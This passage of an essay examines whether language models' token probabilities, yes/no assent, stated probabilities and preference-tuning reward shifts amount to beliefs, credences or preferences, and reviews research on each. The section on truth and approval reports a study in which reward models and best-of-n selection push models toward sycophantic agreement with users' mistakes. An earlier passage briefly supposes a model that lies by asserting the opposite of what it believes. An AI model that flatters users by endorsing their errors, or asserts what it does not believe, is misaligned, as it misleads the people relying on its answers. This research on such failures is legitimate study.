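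Truth recovered from text has a similar limit. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* trained small networks on pairs of simple factual statements, either both right or both filled in at random. The networks memorised the facts, then learned to distinguish the two kinds of pair, and became more confident about the second statement when the first was right. But "right" meant the answer that appeared most often with a given subject, so a widely shared mistake would have counted as right.

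### Proofs about learning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that nobody could learn meaning from text alone. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and reads two people's messages but never sees what the messages are about. Several later proofs make parts of this argument precise.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, gave an imaginary learner more help than any text provides. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression has a fixed value, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and stopping at the first one equivalent to the expression it is studying. Two expressions have the same value exactly when the search stops at the same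 string for both.

If values depend on context, the learner can fail. Suppose texts say "There is a number" and then sentences like "Seven is less than it" or "A thousand is less than it", while the number stays hidden. Even if every such sentence the learner checks is true, it can't tell whether the number is infinite or just larger than anything it has checked, in which case some later sentence will be false. The proof is correct, but it applies only if the learner must perform perfectly on numbers of any size. If the hidden number is below a million, the learner can find it with about 20 well-chosen questions. Seeing the world would help only if the learner could see the number.

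In *Limits for learning with Language Models*, Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) prove that language models can't learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them. They concentrate on sentences with words like "every", and conclude that models will have no formal guarantees on tasks that depend on entailment. This is compatible with the above-chance results on natural sentences, because a test can be informative without being guaranteed to be correct.

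Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a limit on speaker meaning that allows for degrees of success. Let M be what the speaker intends, U the words, and C everything else that speaker and listener share, including the earlier conversation. The uncertainty that the words leave about the intended meaning has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

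The first part is what remains unclear even in context, and the second is what only the context can clear up. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the words satisfies

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The bound holds for any method and any amount of training, because the missing information isn't in the words. If a sentence has two equally common meanings and nothing in it favours either, no method can be right more than half the time.

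Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 short lines from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, as they did in about a fifth of the lines. "Have chewing gum?" could then be about the listener or someone else. Cheng and Cotterell estimated that no method could identify the intended pronoun in more than about 93 per cent of all lines. Reading off the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't gave the right answer 85 per cent of the time. Six models of up to 14 billion parameters, three of them also trained on images, did little better.

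This experiment presented each line without the rest of the script. A model that reads the whole script has part of the context, since an earlier line may show who is speaking to whom, so it could exceed 93 per cent without contradicting the theorem. It would still lack information that appears only in the picture, such as which character the speaker is looking at.

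## What changes when the model is prompted to assert or assent?

The field linguist in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) says "Gavagai?" when a rabbit is in view and records whether the speaker assents or dissents, then tries again when there is no rabbit. This gets an answer even from a speaker who would never have bothered to mention the rabbit. Researchers can likewise ask a language model whether something is so and look at the probability of "yes".

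Asking the model a yes-or-no question removes several influences that distort raw likelihood. The model can answer "yes" whether the question is about a late train or about tellurium, so the probability of its answer no longer includes a penalty for the length and wording of the original sentence. Newsworthiness also matters less, because the question has already raised the subject. Someone who would never write that a banana is yellow will say so if asked. Sentences also no longer compete for probability. "Yes" can have a probability close to 1 both after a question about rain and after a question about a tautology, because the two questions are separate contexts. Long tautologies therefore no longer have to rank last, and equivalent sentences no longer have to get different scores.

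Some of the factors that affect which sentences people say also affect which questions they ask, so they can still influence a model's answers. People rarely ask whether bananas are yellow, and when they ask whether something surprising is true, it is often because it is true. An interpreter also has to know which replies count as assent. Quine's linguist finds out by repeating sentences that people have just volunteered, since they will normally agree with what they have said. Researchers who question models in English assume that "yes" expresses assent and "no" expresses dissent.

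### From "yes" to a credence

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) use such questions to define a model's credence in a proposition p. They call the link between the questions and the credence the Minimal Assent Connection, and they build it up in steps.

The simplest version sets the credence equal to the probability of "yes" after "Is it the case that p?" This is too low, because a model can agree in other words. They therefore add up the probabilities of all affirmative replies, from "sure" to "I couldn't agree more", which gives the assent probability, as(p). The result is still too low, because some replies neither affirm nor deny anything, such as a statement that an AI model can't address the issue. So they also add up the negative replies, which gives ds(p), and leave everything else out:

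cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain bridge is open, and the replies have these invented probabilities.

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.22 |
| Other affirmative replies | 0.08 |
| "No" | 0.08 |
| Other negative replies | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.60 |

The simplest version gives a credence of 0.22, and the assent probability is 0.30. The final version gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Since nobody has a complete list of affirmative and negative replies, Hofweber and colleagues suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice, which here gives 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.08), or about 0.73. They leave open how close this approximation is for real models. One source of error is that a reply beginning with "no" may turn out to be "no doubt about it", which is affirmative.

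Instructing the model to answer yes or no, or blocking all other words, would have avoided the problem of other replies. But this changes the model or the text it is continuing, and the definition was meant to apply to any model as it stands.

Leaving out the other replies can make the credence misleading. It would also be 0.75 if assent had a probability of 0.003, dissent 0.001 and evasive replies 0.996, but it would then depend on a tiny and perhaps unusual part of the distribution. For example, if careful writers tend to answer "It depends which lane you need", most of the remaining plain answers come from careless writers.

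Hedged answers are harder to classify. "I am quite sure that the bridge is open" is clearly a form of assent, but Hofweber and colleagues want to test whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, which they can't do if those expressions help to determine the credence. They propose to split such a reply into "The bridge is open" and "I am quite sure of it", and count only the first. They also restrict the method to what they call revealed belief. If a model has learned to lie by asserting the opposite of what it believes, its answers will give the wrong credence, and they doubt that anyone can yet identify a model's beliefs independently of its text.

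### Saying yes to both

The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard this as a rule that rational believers should follow, so a model can break it and still have credences. Suppose the model in the example, asked whether the bridge is not open, assents and dissents with equal probability. Its credences are then 0.75 that the bridge is open and 0.5 that it is not, which add up to 1.25.

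The argument given for the rule comes from the philosopher James Joyce. We can measure how far credences are from the truth by squaring each one's distance from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false, and adding up the squares. The table compares the model's credences with a pair that adds up to 1.

| Credences in p and not-p | Error if the bridge is open | Error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
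| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 | 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.1406 + 0.1406 = 0.2813 | 0.3906 + 0.3906 = 0.7813 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the bridge is open. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there is an alternative that is closer to the truth however things turn out. This is a reason to obey the rule only for a believer that aims at truth. The next section discusses whether training can give a model such an aim.

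One simple cause of totals above 1 is a bias towards "yes", which survey researchers call acquiescence in people. Suppose the bias multiplies the odds of "yes" against "no" by the same factor k for every question. The odds are 3 to 1 for the question about p and 1 to 1 for the one about not-p. Without the bias, the two odds would be inverses and multiply to 1, so their actual product, 3, must be k². Dividing the odds for p by √3 gives 1.73 to 1, a credence of 0.63, and the same correction gives 0.37 for not-p.

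A uniform bias of this sort would raise all the odds by the same factor, so it would leave the ranking of propositions unchanged and matter only to someone who needed the odds themselves. If the bias is stronger for some questions than for others, such as when the wording suggests that the asker expects agreement, the ranking changes too, and asking about both p and not-p is no longer enough to correct it.

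### Guessing and reporting a chance

A deeper problem with the assent ratio is that it can differ from the credence of every person whose answers the model matches. If a hundred people each have a credence of 0.75 that the bridge is open, and they have to answer yes or no and want to be right, all of them will say "yes". A model that matched their answers perfectly would have an assent ratio of 1. If instead 75 people were certain that the bridge is open and 25 were certain that it is closed, the ratio would be 0.75, although nobody would have that credence.

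Wagner and Abend illustrate the general point with a biased coin and distinguish three quantities for it. In the table's example, the coin lands heads six times in ten, and writers mention heads more often than it occurs.

| Prompt | What an ideal model estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The coin landed on" | How often writers continue with "heads" | "heads" has a probability of, say, 0.7 |
| "Which side will the coin land on?" | The answer most likely to be right | "heads" has a probability of 1 |
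| "How probable is heads?" | The chance of heads | The answer is "0.6" |

Wagner and Abend cite a 2025 study in which models generally favoured heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair, so bias in the first quantity is a concern. The second quantity depends on how answerers turn beliefs into answers. For each possible way of answering, Wagner and Abend multiply the probability that the answerer uses it, given the prompt, by the probability that it produces the answer, and then add the results. If heads is the likelier side, and 80 per cent of answerers always name the likelier side while 20 per cent say "heads" six times in ten, "heads" has a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. This would equal the coin's chance of heads only if every answerer had that chance right and said "heads" with the same probability, which is a poor way to guess.

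This result doesn't depend on training by reward. A base model should behave the same way when its prompt looks like a request for a prediction, as long as the people in its training text who answered such requests were trying to be right. The third prompt avoids the problem, because someone who wants to be accurate and believes the chance is 0.6 will say 0.6.

Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that a model more confident in p should give "yes" a higher probability. That probability may rank propositions by confidence. If people hesitate more over doubtful questions, and sometimes say "no" to things they think slightly more likely than not, the probability of "yes" will rise with their confidence. But it will usually be closer to 0 or 1 than their confidence is, and it may not rank the propositions they are fairly sure of, since they nearly always answer "yes" to each.

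Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that a model therefore has two ways to express uncertainty. Asked for Beyoncé's latest album, it might answer "Cowboy Carter" with a probability of 0.8, or it might answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it" with a probability of 1. In the second case the album title also has a probability of 1, so someone who looked only at the title's probability would think the model far too confident. Hase and colleagues suspect that base models may use the first way and tuned models the second, but they say that nobody can settle this without an independent way to find out what a model knows.

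Wagner and Abend go further and see a category error in the many studies that have found tuned models overconfident because an answer's probability exceeds the share of such answers that are right. They argue that a good guesser should give its best guess a probability close to 1 however unsure it is. They are right that such figures alone don't establish overconfidence. To establish it, a researcher has to look at the model's stated estimate of its chance of being right.

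### Measuring a sentence and asking about it

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with prompting the model. To test whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher can also quote those words in a prompt, ask which word is most likely to come next, and measure the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the answer. Hu and Levy held that a model that did the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

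They ran four experiments on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

| Task | Example or material | Prompted question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Which word comes next? |
| Choose the more plausible word | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which of these words is more likely? |
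| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" | Is this a good English sentence? |
| Choose between two sentences | "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" | Which is the better sentence? |

Direct measurement nearly always did as well as prompting or better. The less a task or prompt resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly its results correlated with the direct ones. Models also did better when a prompt showed them both sentences than when it asked about one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that a model that fails a prompted test may still have learned the relevant pattern. They compared this to the linguists' distinction between competence (what speakers know of their language) and performance (how they use it on a given occasion).

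Wagner and Abend reply that the two sets of probabilities aren't supposed to match, so a gap between them is not a fault in the model. Direct measurement shows how often writers continue with each word. A request for the most likely word has one best answer, and if that is "are", a model that answers well should give it a probability close to 1.

The reply works for the first experiment, where Hu and Levy scored models by the log-probability of the word that came next. A model that puts all its probability on one guess scores very badly when that guess is wrong. The reply works less well for the other three experiments, which counted right and wrong choices. Concentrating probability on the likeliest option doesn't change which option that is, so a model that did the prompted task perfectly should have chosen the arrow over the interview whenever direct measurement favored it. Good guessing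 therefore doesn't explain the cases where prompting led to more wrong choices.

The result may not fully carry over to truth, because Hu and Levy tested plausibility and grammar, and string probability itself contains much of the information about both. For factual statements in eight languages, Srey and colleagues found that asking the models did somewhat better on average than using raw likelihood. Even for grammar, direct measurement is not always better. In a small trial of one GPT-3.5 model on pairs of Chinese sentences, Hu and Levy found that direct measurement was correct 60 per cent of the time and the prompts 80 per cent.

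### Coherence in the newest models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested explicit probability reports from seven recent models. In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. In separate conversations, Potash asked how probable it was that the plant would close, how probable it was that one of the sources, a newspaper, was careful, and how probable closure was if the newspaper was careful or if it was careless. The correct answers fit together as the law of total probability requires:

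0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The first product covers the case in which the newspaper is careful, and the second covers the case in which it is careless. A model can get all the numbers wrong and still be coherent, as long as its direct answer equals the sum of the two products.

The simplest check is whether the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive alternatives add up to 1. The median error was at most 0.02 for every model. The table gives the average gap between the direct answer and the implied one, how much that gap varied across three wordings of the same questions, and how far the direct answer was from the truth. The figures are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. For probabilities near one half, 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

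| Model | Gap between direct and implied answer | Variation with wording | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

For the two best models, the gap averages less than two percentage points. Averaging answers to reworded questions would help GLM more than Gemini, because GLM's gaps mostly scatter around zero, while many of Gemini's stay on the same side of zero however Potash worded the questions. About two thirds of the items described the probabilities only in words such as "usually", so the errors against the truth partly reflect how a model turns those words into numbers.

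The models had the most trouble with conjunctions. Some items asked about a claim that was true only if several smaller claims were all true, and described the reliability of the sources only in words. On these items, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its other answers implied, much as people overrate conjunctions, while Gemini tended to give it a lower one. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

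In all seven models, answers with larger gaps were further from the truth, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this correlation is automatic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. But the correlation means an interpreter can detect some unreliable answers without knowing the facts.

The results look much worse under the stricter criterion of exact coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares separately measured individual and conditional probabilities, and finds that at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs are exactly coherent, though the rest would typically need only modest adjustments. Exact coherence is a poor test of whether something has credences, because hardly anyone would pass it.

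### Confidence in recalled facts

Potash's prompts contain all the evidence and use invented names, so the models had to work out probabilities from the prompts alone. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked about facts that a model has to recall. Their main results come from one model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which answered each question 16 times. They measured its confidence in an answer in three ways. They asked it to state the probability that the answer was right. They asked it whether the answer was true or false and divided the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False", which is the yes-or-no approximation with different words. They also counted the share of the 16 answers that agreed.

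| | Stated probability | "True" against "False" | Share of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from a total of 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0 by construction |
| Average error on conjunctions | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Right answers ranked above wrong ones | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The top row covers different answers to the same question, such as several years for one event. At most one can be right, but the model's "True" probabilities for them added up to about 5. A strong bias towards assent would produce this result. The word "True" can't be the whole cause, though, because the stated probabilities added up to even more. The model was also judging answers it had just given, so it may have been biased towards its own answers in particular.

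People have a milder form of the same fault. According to *Beyond Calibration*, the probabilities they give a hypothesis and its opposite add up to about 1, but those they give three or more exhaustive alternatives add up to more than 1. Potash's models may have avoided this because each prompt described all the alternatives, whereas a prompt to judge only "1964" doesn't mention 1962.

The calibration error measures how far the model's confidence is from the share of its answers that are right. A model that was always certain and was right 22 per cent of the time would have an error of 0.78, and the stated probabilities were nearly all extreme. This also explains why they did well on conjunctions. If the model is certain of the whole and of each part, the probability of the whole equals the product of the probabilities of its parts, because 1 = 1 × 1.

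Repeated answers were much better calibrated, but they were incoherent in other ways. Some questions needed two steps, such as finding who wrote a book and then where that person was born. Telling the model the answer to the first step should make it at least as confident, yet its confidence fell in 31 per cent of cases. Rephrasing a question changed confidence by 0.16 on average. In a smaller test on a Llama model, telling it to think step by step cut the error on conjunctions from 0.24 to 0.14 but hardly reduced the effect of rephrasing.

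So explicit reports don't always do better. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 study in which stated probabilities were better calibrated than word probabilities, and a 2024 study in which stated probabilities were often poorly calibrated. They think further training can correct poor calibration, but that the probability of a guess is the wrong quantity however well a model is trained. The argument is sound, but a poor estimate of the right quantity can be less useful than a good estimate of the wrong one, as it was for this Qwen model. Potash's results suggest that the best recent models report probabilities well when the evidence is in the prompt, but they don't show how well those models would do with facts they learned only partly in training.

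To find out how far incoherence comes from the training text, Hase and colleagues generated their own text, 204 million tokens about a made-up world based on Wikidata, a database of facts. It included sentences with "and", "or" and "not" and sentences that called others true or false. They then trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on this text alone. The model memorised over 90 per cent of the facts, but the probabilities it assigned were not logically consistent. On measures where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.40 for sentences about truth and falsity, 0.34 for "and", 0.22 for "not" and 0.21 for "or". When they retrained it to say that a writer had gone to a different university, it did not start treating that statement as true.

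Hofweber and colleagues summarise this work favourably, writing that the model's probabilities appear to track how incoherent its training text was. The logical scores support Hase and colleagues' own, less favourable reading that the model doesn't seem to have learned what the connectives mean, though they allow that a larger model might have. Their training text contained no questions, so the experiment doesn't test assent directly. It does show that a model can reliably reproduce a sentence without giving a matching probability to the claim that the sentence is true.

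### Whose answer is it?

A person who says "yes" usually speaks for herself, but a model trained to continue text may be estimating what the person answering in that text would say. Hase and colleagues describe a view, which they trace to Jacob Andreas, that a language model simulates the people who wrote a text and that only those simulated people have beliefs. They counter that tuning rewards true and consistent answers, but say it isn't known how much difference this makes.

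In Wagner and Abend's account, a prompt can change the assumed answerer. Given a prompt, the probability of each way of answering is proportional to how common that way is in general, multiplied by how likely the prompt would be if someone were answering that way. In an invented example, a model treats 70 per cent of answerers as informed and 30 per cent as believers in popular myths. Asked whether lightning can strike the same place twice, the informed say "yes" 95 per cent of the time and the believers 10 per cent. The probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.70.

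Suppose the prompt also includes an earlier question and answer in which the same person agrees that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. If an informed person would say this 5 per cent of the time and a believer in myths 90 per cent, the weights become 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Only 11 per cent of the probability then remains with informed answerers, and the probability of "yes" falls to about 0.20. The model's credence, as Hofweber and colleagues define it, has therefore dropped from 0.70 to 0.20, although the earlier exchange contains no information about lightning.

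An interpreter could test a real model by changing only the speaker. If the prompt introduces a farmer who trusts proverbs, an answer the farmer would give shows little, because a person asked to play the farmer would give it too. A more revealing test leaves the question addressed to the model and adds only incidental cues, such as spelling mistakes or a wrong answer about goldfish. If the model was giving its own view, these cues should not change its answer about lightning. The interpreter would have to compare any change with the effect of rephrasing alone, which was already considerable in Matta and colleagues' tests. The interpreter should also ask what is really the case, whatever the farmer thinks. If that answer stays the same across speakers, it is a better candidate for the model's own view than the answer to the plain question.

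Whether such an answer would be an assertion depends on what assertion is. For Davidson, someone who asserts a sentence represents himself as holding it true. The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that to assert something is to take on a responsibility to justify it if challenged. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks assertion is defined by the rule that one must assert only what one knows. On all three accounts assertion is an act, so a probability of "yes" is at most a disposition to assert.

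A base model that continues an interview meets none of these conditions when it produces the interviewee's "yes", just as a novelist does not assert what a character says. A tuned model that answers in its own name comes closer to Brandom's condition, since it can give reasons when a user challenges it and can withdraw what it said. But it is unclear whether the model can be responsible for anything, or whether the responsibility falls on the company that runs it. Williamson's rule could apply to a model only if the model knows something, which, on the usual view of knowledge, requires it to believe something.

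Wagner and Abend's flat Earth example shows why it matters who is speaking. If one person in ten believes the Earth is flat, a model that answers in proportion to popular belief will confidently say so in one conversation in ten. Each answer might be a fair sample of human opinion, but together they don't express any one speaker's view. Wagner and Abend would rather have the model say in every conversation that most people think the Earth is round, that the evidence supports them, and that some people disagree.

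Asking for an explicit probability doesn't specify whose estimate the model should give either. When asked "How likely is rain tomorrow?", a base model may produce the number a typical forecaster would give, but it may produce a higher one if the prompt introduces the person answering as a nervous bride.

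## Is likelihood a preference for saying a sentence?

A log-probability might still express a preference for saying one sentence instead of another. On this reading, a model that ranks "Lightning never strikes twice" above "Lightning often strikes twice" would rather say the first sentence, but it needn't believe the proverb or want it to be true.

A well-known theory of choice seems to support this. In 1959 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that people choose partly at random, but choose an option more often the more they value it. In a standard form of the theory, the probability of choosing y is

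p(y) = exp(u(y)) / [the sum of exp(u(z)) over all options z],

where u(y) is the utility of y, or how much the person values it. Softmax turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities by the same formula. If we set the utility of saying each sentence equal to its log-probability, the language model fits Luce's theory exactly.

Log probability can be called a utility for anything with random outcomes. A loaded die that lands on six half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time has a "utility" of −0.69 for six and −2.30 for each of the others. Calling these numbers preferences adds nothing to the frequencies, since every die has such numbers.

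Luce's theory makes testable predictions about people because they choose from different menus. If a diner orders soup on 40 per cent of his visits, fish on 40 and salad on 20, he should still order soup twice as often as salad when the fish has run out. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* gives a general test. If we multiply choice frequencies around a cycle of overlapping menus, the product must be the same in both directions, which is always true when there is only one menu.

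In a fixed context, a base model has only one menu, the set of all possible strings. If we blocked all one-word answers except two and rescaled the probabilities, the odds between those two would stay the same by arithmetic. If we instead listed two answers in the prompt, the odds might change, but the context would change too, so a defender of the preference reading could assign new utilities. Requiring the same utilities in every context would make the claim testable but false, since the ranking of the two lightning sentences can reverse when the preceding words change.

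In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks what we gain by attributing desires to a chatbot. He follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has the beliefs and desires we need to attribute to it to predict its behaviour. We can predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to capture a bishop, without knowing how its program works. A desire to produce the most likely next word is much less useful. To predict anything from it, we would also have to attribute detailed beliefs about which word comes next in each context, which would amount to describing how the model works. Frankish thinks we can predict a chatbot's replies by attributing just one desire to it, to play a "chat game" in which the player gives cooperative answers.

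### Treating writers as experts

The best case for finding a preference in a base model comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*. They use inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert was pursuing. Suppose that the writers of the training text were near-optimal experts who chose their words with some randomness, much as in Luce's theory. The reward for a complete response is then

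reward = α × log-probability + a constant for the prompt,

where α measures the randomness.

This is the same relabelling with an added assumption about where the text came from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, also lists that assumption as a condition of the proof. Even if the assumption were true, the reward would be the writers', and it might not match any single writer's. If half the writers in some context want to console a friend and half want to explain lightning, the log-probabilities of the combined text match neither group's rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a response that occurs often in the training text gets a higher reward, so the proverb would get a high reward just because people repeat it often.

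They tested the idea by using log-probabilities to pick the better of two responses in RM-Bench, a collection of such pairs. The average accuracy was 70.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for the best preference-trained reward model in their comparison. But the log-probabilities came from a tuned model, so the result doesn't show that the preference existed before tuning. On mathematics and code, the accuracy was only 57 and 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

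### What the change in likelihood reveals

Training by reward gives the reading some content. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the problem of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be aware of it but shouldn't assert it half the time. Developers therefore train the model to maximise

average reward − β × drift.

Drift is the average, over the tuned model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become than it was in the starting model. The number β sets how heavily drift counts. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible model gives response y to prompt x the probability

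p_tuned(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log[p_tuned(y | x) / p_start(y | x)] + β × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the change in log-probability gives the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

Suppose someone asks whether lightning strikes twice, and the starting model gives the proverb "lightning never strikes twice" a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.1. The true answer gets a reward of 1, every other answer gets 0, and β is 0.5.

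| Answer | Starting probability | exp(reward / β) | Product | Tuned probability | β × change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proverb | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| The truth | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| All others | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.25 |

The last column differs from the rewards only by a constant of 0.25. The truth now has a share of 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.60) = 0.55 against the proverb. Its log-odds against the proverb have risen from −1.79 to 0.21. This change of 2 equals the difference in reward divided by β.

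The tuned model's ranking alone could have been misleading. If β had been 1, the truth would have had a share of only 0.31, and the proverb would still have ranked first despite earning less reward. Subtracting the starting log-probabilities removes the proverb's initial advantage. It also removes differences between wordings, since two phrasings that earn the same reward become likelier by the same factor.

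The constant limits what an interpreter can compare. If developers added 10 to the reward for every answer to the lightning question, the best model would be the same, so the change in log-probability can rank two answers to one question but not an answer about lightning against one about the capital of France. Davidson's interpreter needs a single ranking of all the agent's sentences.

The rewards usually come from people who compare pairs of responses. Developers commonly assume that raters prefer y to z with probability exp(r(y)) / [exp(r(y)) + exp(r(z))], which is Luce's formula for a choice between two options. Under this formula, if two rewards differ by 1, raters pick the response with the higher reward 73 per cent of the time. Raters see many different pairs, so their choices can fail to fit the formula. The formula describes the raters' preferences about what the model should say.

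Another experiment by Li and colleagues used a model's own log-probability as the reward. If α equals β, training with this reward squares the starting probabilities and rescales them, so odds of 6 to 1 for the proverb become 36 to 1. This helps when the right answer is already the most likely, which may be why their training raised a mathematics language model's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. They warn that the same method could reward a model for falsehoods that fit the patterns it has learned.

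### Departures from the ideal

In practice, training doesn't reach the optimum the formula describes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews favourably. For the same amount of drift, proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, earned less reward than their own method, even when they gave it the true reward instead of an estimate. An interpreter who applied the formula to the resulting model would get the rewards somewhat wrong.

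The change in log-probability can also depend on wording, which the ideal formula does not allow. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with an ordinary reward model, which calculates a score from the network's internal representation of a response. They trained both kinds on the same preferences, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The change in log-probability was usually less accurate than the ordinary reward model on paraphrased or translated test responses, though it did as well or better on new subjects. Their analysis shows that training a model to favour one response can leave the log-probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. The measured preference may therefore be partly a preference for particular words.

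A large change in log-probability doesn't mean the model will say the sentence, either. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of routes through a network of points. Only one route in each pair visited every point once and returned to the start. On new pairs, the change in log-probability favoured the valid route 99.3 per cent of the time, yet the model never produced a valid route. A response whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion is a thousand times more likely, but it will still almost never appear.

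### Truth, approval and form

Even a perfectly recovered reward may not reward truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

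They then had a model produce several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses led to more agreement where the average reward favoured agreement, and to more correction where it favoured correction. So the reward pushed the model towards truth on most prompts and towards flattery on many others.

The average reward doesn't always predict which kind of response becomes more likely, because the formula gives extra weight to very high rewards. Suppose every correction earns 1, while 90% of agreeing responses earn 0 and 10% earn 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.3. The total probability of corrections rises when β is 2, but when β is 1 the total probability of agreeing responses rises instead, because the few that earn 3 become about 20 times more likely before rescaling.

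Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because they find an agreeing answer more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the researchers expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

Rewards can also favour answers for their form. When Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 with a simple prompt to judge summaries, it chose longer and more repetitive ones than people did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method that penalises length to correct a similar bias in rewards based on log-probabilities.

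Checkable rewards avoid the raters' biases. A program can test whether code works or a proof is valid, and Shapira and colleagues regard any systematic bias in such a reward as a mistake in its specification. But the reward still only favours passing the check, so if an answer key gives the wrong date for a battle, the wrong date earns the reward. There is also no automatic check for most of what people say in conversation.

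### Does tuning for truth produce beliefs?

If rewards do favour truth, they may change the kind of state a model has, as well as what it says. Hofweber and colleagues argue that each kind of mental state has its own standard of correctness. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one. But if she believes she is, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it gives her confidence in the kitchen.

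Hofweber and colleagues apply this to base models. Training adjusts a base model's internal states only to predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. The model may come to represent the world because this helps with prediction, but a simpler, false representation would be just as good if it predicted equally well. They conclude that a base model's internal states are not beliefs, even if those states represent the world. If so, their measure of credence from "yes" and "no" answers would not measure belief in a base model.

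They think tuning can change this. If raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth can become part of those states' standard of correctness. A camera might have the same effect by making the states respond to what is in front of it. Training on text that someone has selected for being true might also have this effect, but training on text that merely happens to be true would not.

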